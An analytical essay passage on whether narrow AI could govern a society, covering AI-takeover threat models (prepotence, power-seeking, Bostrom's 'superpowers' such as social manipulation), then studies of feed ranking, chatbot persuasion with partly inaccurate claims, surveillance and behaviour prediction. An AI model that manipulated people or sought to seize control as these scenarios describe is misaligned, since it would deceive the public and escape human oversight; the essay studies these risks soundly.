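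Markets, custom and delegation similarly reduce what a central government must handle. If the city raises the price of water, each household decides whether to give up baths, the garden or washing the car, and no official needs to know which. Neighbours who disapprove of green lawns during a drought enforce an unwritten rule against watering them. If district engineers deal with 56 of the 64 kinds of disturbance, the centre needs its 8 responses only for the remaining 8.

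In all of these cases, households, neighbours and engineers respond instead of the centre. The arrangements also create new problems, since a higher price may leave poor families short of water and the centre then has to help them. Still, the demands on a governing machine depend heavily on the kind of state it runs. A government that sets every price and allocates every flat must make far more decisions at the centre than one that collects taxes and leaves most choices to the population. A fairly limited machine might manage the second kind, because people would be doing much of the governing themselves.

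### Whether power requires generality

Several writers on AI catastrophe argue that a system could become extremely powerful without being general. They mostly discuss AI that seizes control of society or destroys it, not AI that governs it, but their arguments are still relevant because a system that could take control would have at least some of what a government needs. How strongly these arguments support a role for narrow systems in governing depends on how wide a range of abilities the writers assume in the powerful systems they describe.

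Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. They deliberately avoid the idea of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They compare some prepotent systems to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal. The virus only has to overcome the animal's immune system, which they call a domain-specific problem.

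Critch and Krueger name three capabilities of very different breadth that might each be enough for prepotence. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. No narrow system could do that. Another is the ability to copy itself and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene. This is the closest to the virus, but a virus reproduces using its host's cells, whereas a machine that multiplied in the physical world would need mines, factories and electricity. Such a machine also would not be governing anyone, just as a virus does not govern its host.

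The third capability is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that one person's highly influential language did much to bring about the Holocaust. But that person also had the ordinary range of human abilities, a party, a police force and an army. The example shows how dangerous persuasion can be when combined with such resources, but it does not show that a system capable only of persuasion could rule.

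Critch and Krueger also describe a case in which no individual system is prepotent. Autonomous companies in mining, manufacturing and finance might together sustain an economy that no longer needed people, who would then have nothing to bargain with. They count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, so what they call a system can be broad even if every part of it is narrow.

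Carlsmith (2021) likewise argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that dangerous AI does not have to be AGI. His criterion is "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can qualify.

But the systems in Carlsmith's main argument also have to make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model has to be broad enough to represent the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people. He calls this second property "strategic awareness". AlphaGo lacks it because its model covers only the Go board. A system could therefore meet his conditions with a few outstanding skills, but it would need broad knowledge of human society. Carlsmith accepts that his threshold for capability is low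 enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He favours a more precise threshold that requires much broader abilities and resembles AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, but he does not think a system has to meet it to be dangerous.

Carlsmith says that specialised tools are often better at their own job, just as the best torches are better than the one in a phone, but that a single assistant is easier to coordinate than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. He suggests that some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, provide too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers may have to start with a more general system. The same could be true of much policy-setting, since a city with millions of meter readings to learn from may have had only three or four serious droughts.

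*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the sudden catastrophe people usually picture would be just as decisive if an extremely capable narrow system caused it instead of AGI. The paper contrasts this with a gradual process in which smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. No system in that process needs to be able to run anything as a whole. Both routes are evidence that narrow systems could do enormous damage, but damaging a society takes much less ability than keeping its hospitals open.

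Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to describing the abilities a ruler would use. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Strategising covers achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, and social manipulation includes winning support. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

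Social manipulation could be a fairly narrow skill, but strategising well enough to overcome the opposition of the whole world could not, because it would involve anticipating what armies, courts, banks and voters might do. Bostrom argues that an AI could start with a few narrow skills and use them to acquire others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. But by Chollet's definition, a system that can efficiently acquire whatever skills it needs is already highly intelligent, and it would no longer be narrow by the time it took control.

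Bostrom also suggests that a "wise singleton" could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with strength in only a few narrow areas. Such a singleton is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. This assumes that two of the hardest problems of government, judging well and dealing with rivals, are already solved.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single quantity that can be higher or lower, and skill at prediction and planning. The first includes breadth by definition, but the third doesn't specify how many subjects the predictions and plans have to cover.

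In the discussion below the reading group's guide, one participant imagines a program that can only buy and sell shares but trades so well that it comes to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that people would shut the stock markets before one trader became that dominant. The program's shares would be valuable only as long as companies and courts recognised its ownership. To protect them, the program or its owners would have to win over politicians, fight lawsuits and respond to new laws, and skill at trading would help little with these tasks.

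## Influencing what a population believes and does

In the drought example, a program that tried several text messages on different households and kept the most effective one could be entirely narrow. Influence is the level of governing that narrow systems are most likely to manage alone. There are three reasons to expect this:

- Feedback is plentiful. Billions of people react to messages in ways that software can record, so developers have a great many examples to train on.
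- The task is fairly isolated. Changing one person's mind depends little on events elsewhere, so a system may not need to know much about the world.
- Human psychology is stable. Data about what moves people should stay useful for years, whereas data about share prices soon goes out of date.

The mathematician Jonathan Tennenbaum wrote in Asia Times in 2023 that even primitive devices can manipulate people, as behaviourist psychologists showed long before modern AI. But persuasion is only one of the four ways of changing what people do, and the other three (restrictions, incentives and instructions) usually require authority.

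### How a feed ranks posts

Social media feeds are the most widely used narrow systems of this kind. When someone opens an app, a ranking program goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects hundreds or thousands of posts that the user might see, some of them from accounts the user doesn't follow.
2. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or hide it. The estimates come from records of what this user and similar users did with earlier posts.
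3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, usually after some adjustments, such as limiting how many come from one account.
5. It records what the user does, which improves later estimates.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

$$s(u,x) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,x)$$

The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a few months before it became X, gave each post a score for each user. To calculate the score, it multiplied the probability that the user would take each action by a weight the company had given that action, then added the results.

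Suppose a social media company's ranking program gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10 and hiding a post a weight of −20. For a friend's holiday photo, the program predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that the user hides it. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. For an insulting post about a politician, the chances are 4%, 5% and 0.5%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.44 and appears first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, the photo scores 0.10 and the insulting post scores 0.04, so the photo appears first.

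Nothing in this calculation represents politics, anger or a society. The program would rank two posts about gardening the same way if the probabilities were the same. It can still affect what millions of people read about politics, because all the political knowledge is in the posts, which other people wrote.

Ranking weights that reward engagement can favour hostile posts without anyone intending it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which sensational, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to an opposing group, attracted more engagement than others.

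### Experiments on Facebook and X

The largest experiment on political influence tested a voting message and did not depend on a ranking program. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with photos of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the message without the photos, and a similar number saw no message. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues compared samples of these groups with public voting records and estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes. Of these, 60,000 were direct effects, or about one for every thousand people who saw the message, and the other 280,000 came indirectly through friends. Without the photos, the message had no detectable effect on turnout.

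Everyone in the main group saw the same message apart from the photos, so the result depended on Facebook's reach and people's friendships rather than on sophisticated software. The experiment shows that a very simple intervention can increase turnout. Because the message favoured no party, the experiment does not show that such an intervention can decide who wins.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which they put posts in chronological order, reduced the number of reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes measurably affected polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed substantially changed how much political content people saw and led them to use the platforms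 less.

These results do not rule out an effect from first using a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Users who switched the other way did not change their views.

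Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Another of the researchers, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost that the effects on opinions were small by the usual statistical conventions but had appeared in only seven weeks. These effects come from about 1,200 people who were using the chronological feed before the experiment. They may not be typical, since X's default was the ranked feed.

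Two other experiments used browser extensions to reorder posts without the platforms' cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days and changed their feeds for the last seven. A language model identified posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down the feed made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with three years or more of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of moving posts down could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

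Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They tried five rankings designed to promote constructive posts, reliable news or material that appeals to both parties. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The full index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 51st percentile. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

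Piccardi and colleagues used a general language model to read posts, and so did two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested. Two other rankings in the Stray study used classifiers that Google's Jigsaw unit had built to rate comments for qualities such as compassion, reasoning and insult. One of these two, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarization significantly on its own. A general model was therefore convenient for ranking posts but not necessary.

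### Whether feeds erode social cohesion

Some writers on AI risk believe that narrow systems are already endangering whole civilisations. They think feeds that maximise engagement promote the most divisive issues and so erode social cohesion (roughly, people's willingness to take each other's interests into account). In their view, nations that lose enough cohesion collapse. This process requires neither a general system nor anyone who intends the result.

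The experiments support only some of this. Exposure to hostile posts seems to make people slightly more hostile. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they targeted received no more engagement than moderate political posts, and in the 2023 experiment X's own ranking had no significant effect on affective polarization. Feelings about the opposing party are only one aspect of cohesion, and no experiment of this kind can test whether a nation is heading for collapse.

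The experiments may have missed a larger effect, because each changed the feeds of a few thousand people while the rest of society stayed the same. If ranking programs influence what politicians say and what journalists write about, they also affect the control group, and comparing the groups won't reveal that influence. Stray and colleagues expect a platform to reduce polarization more than their study did if it changed everyone's feed, partly because people who post would adapt to the new ranking. For the same reason, existing rankings could do more harm than the experiments suggest.

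Feeds may therefore have damaged cohesion over many years, but the evidence that they threaten civilisation is weak. Even if the damage is real, it is a side effect that no one directs, and governing a population means moving it towards chosen goals.

### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a ranking program, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a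 person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

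These figures are average movements along a scale, so a 13-point shift does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Without these limits, the models may simply have presented more arguments in the time available, rather than having any special insight into the people they were talking to.

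Most of the effect later disappeared. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Small models trained to persuade

The models in these experiments were general systems used for a narrow task, like the housing office's complaint sorter, so their success doesn't show that persuasion requires a general system.

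In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. One model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a laptop. By itself it shifted opinions by about 6 points. When the researchers added a second model they had trained to predict which replies would be most persuasive, the shift rose to about 9 points. The combination was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

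The experiment shows that a persuasive system can be small and cheap, but it leaves open whether one can be narrow, because both parts of this system were general in origin. The model that judged the replies was a version of GPT-4o. The small model had learned from a very broad collection of text, and training it directly on successful conversations made no significant difference to its persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that its original training took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than seven times the threshold above which the European Commission presumes that a language model is general-purpose.

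The same experiments weaken the idea that persuasion is an isolated task. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of checkable factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A system that argues about 707 issues with facts needs broad knowledge, covering subjects such as railways, immigration and hospital waiting times. Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly, even if human psychology does not. A program that argued only about saving water could work with far less, though none of the systems tested was that specialised.

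Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. However, telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. A government that relied on such a system could persuade people at first and then lose their trust when journalists checked the claims.

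### Getting people to act

A government usually needs people to do something, and a changed opinion may not lead to action. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* measured only opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI increased the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

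Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the AI changed opinions and how many extra signatures it produced. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This is a problem for the argument from plentiful feedback. A developer can collect thousands of opinion ratings within minutes of each conversation, but a system trained on them may get no better at making people act. Clicks on a feed have the same weakness, and they become even less reliable as a measure once people treat them as a target (Goodhart's law). Feedback on lasting effects is much scarcer. The researchers had to wait months to learn how much of the 12.9-point shift remained.

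The actions in these experiments, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus, were also much easier than getting vaccinated, paying a new tax or moving out of a flood zone. In the last of the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

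### How people resist

Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that intelligence is much less useful for controlling people than intelligent people like to think. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that goes wrong in carrying out a plan. Elkus considers other people the greatest source of friction because they have their own interests, mislead whoever is in charge and sometimes act against their own good. His main public policy example is the failure of American health authorities to get enough people to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite their expertise and information.

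People also change their behaviour in response to systems that try to manage them. Elkus describes how Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the companies' software raise prices, and how fake users produce fake clicks across the internet. These cases weaken two of the arguments for narrow systems, since some of the plentiful feedback is false and people's responses can change even if their basic psychology doesn't.

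The petition experiments, published three years later, count against the strongest version of Elkus's view, because a chatbot got people to act without having any authority over them. But it succeeded mostly with people who already agreed, and nobody was arguing for the other side. The pandemic is a better guide to harder cases, although it can't show how well a more persuasive system would have done. Elkus accepts that his objections do not decisively refute stories in which a machine takes control.

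Rival persuaders are a particularly important obstacle to influence. If a government and its opponents use equally good systems on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. That would give a few people a great deal of power, but they, rather than the AI, would still decide how to use it.

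Labeling messages as AI-written may not do much to protect people from persuasion. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far has not found that people become harder to persuade when they know an AI wrote a message.

### From one opinion to a whole society

Persuasive conversations are hard to deliver to a whole population. The participants in these studies were paid, and few people are likely to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot unpaid. If 2% of a city's million adults agreed to a conversation and responded as the participants did, average agreement across the city would rise by about a quarter of a point at first, and about 0.04 points would remain after several months. Repeated conversations might preserve more of the effect, but researchers have not yet tested this.

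Feeds already reach enormous numbers of people every day, but their measured effects on each person are small. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. The Facebook turnout experiment is a good example. A small effect could still be decisive if an election were close or if the effect built up over many years.

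Even a system that reached many people and had lasting effects on them would not be steering a society if it could shift only one opinion at a time. If a city persuaded people to use less water, the water company's income would fall, and somebody would have to decide whether to raise prices or cut repairs. A campaign for higher prices might then reduce support for the mayor, who needs votes for a new reservoir. A program trained to change one opinion cannot compare these effects or decide which opinion should change next.

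Tennenbaum imagines that a "supersystem" could fill this gap, with higher-level AI setting the goals of the systems below it. For example, one AI could adjust the rules another uses to filter social media, aiming to reduce the likelihood of unrest estimated by a third. He believes that such a hierarchy could take control of a society without anyone intending it. But he also says the higher levels would be difficult to train, because it is unclear what counts as a right decision, there is no adequate database of past decisions, and the consequences appear only slowly, through what the lower systems do. The level that sets the goals of persuasion therefore lacks the plentiful feedback that makes a feed-ranking program effective.

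## Observing and predicting a population

A city has to know what people are doing before it can fine them for wasting water or decide which of their opinions to change. Predicting what they will probably do next helps it plan. Governments have long gathered this information from censuses, tax returns and informers. Software now supplies much more of it, and most of that software can be narrow.

### From a photograph to a judgement

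Suppose the police photograph a crowd and want to know who is likely to join a banned demonstration next week. They first have to identify the people in the photograph. A face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The program compares each new list with those in a database and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. A higher threshold misses fewer people but produces more false matches.

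The next step is to classify what each person is doing, for instance as "carrying a banner" or "walking past". Somebody has to define these categories and label examples for a program to learn from. The last step is to predict who will demonstrate. A program goes through records of people whose later behaviour the police already know, finds which characteristics went with demonstrating, and uses them to calculate a probability for each person in the crowd.

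A narrow system can do each step because the input and output have a fixed form and there are past cases with known answers. The face-matching program needs no information about what a demonstration is. Three of the four capabilities that Shevlane and Dafoe consider useful for exercising power correspond to these steps.

Errors accumulate across the steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 86% of the time. The prediction program also cannot detect that the first program gave it the wrong man's record.

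### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some evidence suggests that this kind of observation helps a state control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

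Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most of it were also the places with the most unrest. This made it hard to measure whether the technology worked. The researchers got around the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect in prefectures (the districts below provinces) whose security agencies had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half if the agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

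These estimates are less certain than they would be in an experiment, because nobody assigned the technology to prefectures at random. The study also counts contracts and has no data on how the police used the software. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The recognition software was narrow machine learning, and people did the rest of the work. After buying it, police departments hired fewer officers, but a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, where they could analyse its output. Officials still decided which gatherings to suppress, and the software could not resolve the grievances behind them.

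### Finding a few people among millions

Even a very accurate program has trouble finding people of a rare kind. Suppose a security service scans a population of ten million for the 1,000 who are planning violence. Its test flags 99% of the targets (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
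| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged person is a target is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{990}{990 + 99{,}990} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. If checking each flag took an officer one day, the service would need about 460 officers for a year, and they would spend almost all of it on innocent people.

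The specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for half the flagged people to be targets. The service could also run a second, equally accurate test on everyone the first one flagged. If the errors of the two tests were independent, about 980 targets and 1,000 other people would remain flagged. In practice the errors often coincide, because two programs that use the same out-of-date address will get the same person wrong.

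The problem arises because the targets are rare. If a million of the ten million people had misreported their income, the same test would flag 990,000 of them and 90,000 others, so 92% of the flags would be correct. A narrow program might therefore be very useful to a tax office even if it is nearly useless for finding terrorists.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused their childcare benefits. It often demanded that they repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

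From 2013 the authority used an AI program that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk and gave officials no reasons for its scores.

But the program only selected cases for checking. Officials made the accusations, and also investigated whole groups of parents whose childcare agencies were under suspicion. The ruinous repayments came from a strict reading of the law, under which one fault could cancel a year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. A perfect risk score would have spared many families an investigation, but a family that had made a small mistake could still have had to repay the whole year's benefit.

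### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated debts without machine learning. It compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, a program divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The program averaged her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had earned nothing, and calculated that the government had overpaid her. She owed the money unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

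In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on such averages alone. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The officials who ran Robodebt already knew that many people have irregular earnings, so the mistake can't be blamed on the lack of a broader system that might have recognised this. According to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The government went ahead anyway, and automation made the mistake easy to repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

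### Predicting individual lives

Risk scores like the Dutch one are based on the assumption that a person's records reveal a good deal about what that person will do. The best-known test of this assumption gave discouraging results. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also had the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

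The organisers scored the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where y is the true outcome for family i, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the data the teams could see. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than if the team had ignored the family's history and guessed the average. For 0.05, the improvement is under 3%.

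A model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, the largest errors were for the families who had been evicted, the ones a housing office would most want to find.

This is only one dataset, and it left out where families lived. Methods have also improved since 2017. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome and the data. Still, many different methods failed on the same families, which suggests that the main obstacle was missing information, such as an illness that had not happened yet. A broader system with the same records would lack that information too.

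Language models have not clearly solved the problem of predicting how people will react. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* (2026) describes a test in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. They were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common response would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, limited to likes and dislikes, the best models did clearly better than chance after the researchers corrected for how common each response was. Giving the models more detail about each person hardly helped.

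A government can often manage without individual predictions, because random differences between people largely cancel out in a big group. If each of 100,000 families independently has a 3% chance of eviction, nobody can say which ones will lose their homes, but the total will very probably be between 2,890 and 3,110. A housing office can book enough emergency accommodation from that range alone. The calculation fails if a recession, for example, changes the 3% chance for every family at once.

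### Centaur

Psychologists have traditionally predicted behaviour with a separate model for each kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these models with a single system, Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which one pays better.

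The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. On average, it gave the option each person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. (These averages are geometric means, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

The difference was much larger when the task changed. Centaur's training data included no experiments with three options. In one such experiment, the equivalent figure was 66% for Centaur and 38% for a specialised model. Random guessing would give 33%. Centaur also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its additional training had included no logic experiments.

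Critics mostly dispute what this success means. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that in one task Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning ahead and repeating whatever was rewarded last time, but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

An official who only wants to know what people will do might care less about how a model arrives at its answer than about the limits of its data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came disproportionately from rich Western countries and that the data don't record individual differences, such as age or personality. Choosing between slot machines in a laboratory is also very different from deciding whether to pay a tax.

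### Simulated respondents

Other researchers use language models to imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. When the model answered a large social survey on behalf of each person, it matched about 69% of their answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. The study divides 69% by 81% to give the model a relative accuracy of 85%. Simulations that used only basic facts such as age and sex scored 71% on the same measure.

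Current political questions are harder. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate survey participants and compared the results with three real surveys from early 2026. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points. They overestimated President Trump's approval (46%, when it was 34%) and underestimated the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres (3%, when it was 25%).

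Pew Research Center used the model at a low reasoning setting. A higher setting might have done better, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of only about three points. The errors were also unpredictable. The simulation somewhat overestimated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare but greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity, so a government could not correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on another study in which such "digital twins" failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

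More training on human responses does improve a language model's predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

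### Predicting the results of experiments

Policymakers usually care more about how much an intervention would change people's opinions than about what people think now. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, a 2026 paper in Nature led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The researchers had the model answer in the role of many imaginary Americans, then compared the answers of those who had seen a particular message with the answers of those who had not. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

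A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects well, but its estimates of their sizes can still be wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026) reports that GPT-4 overestimated effects by about a factor of two, as people also tend to, and that it was considerably less accurate on 15 large studies involving field experiments. A city could use such a model to choose the best of several messages, but if it relied on the predicted effect sizes, it would save far less water than planned.

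Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested their system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and it predicted 78% of the results correctly. It was least accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments came from well-known publications, the model's training data might have included some of the results.

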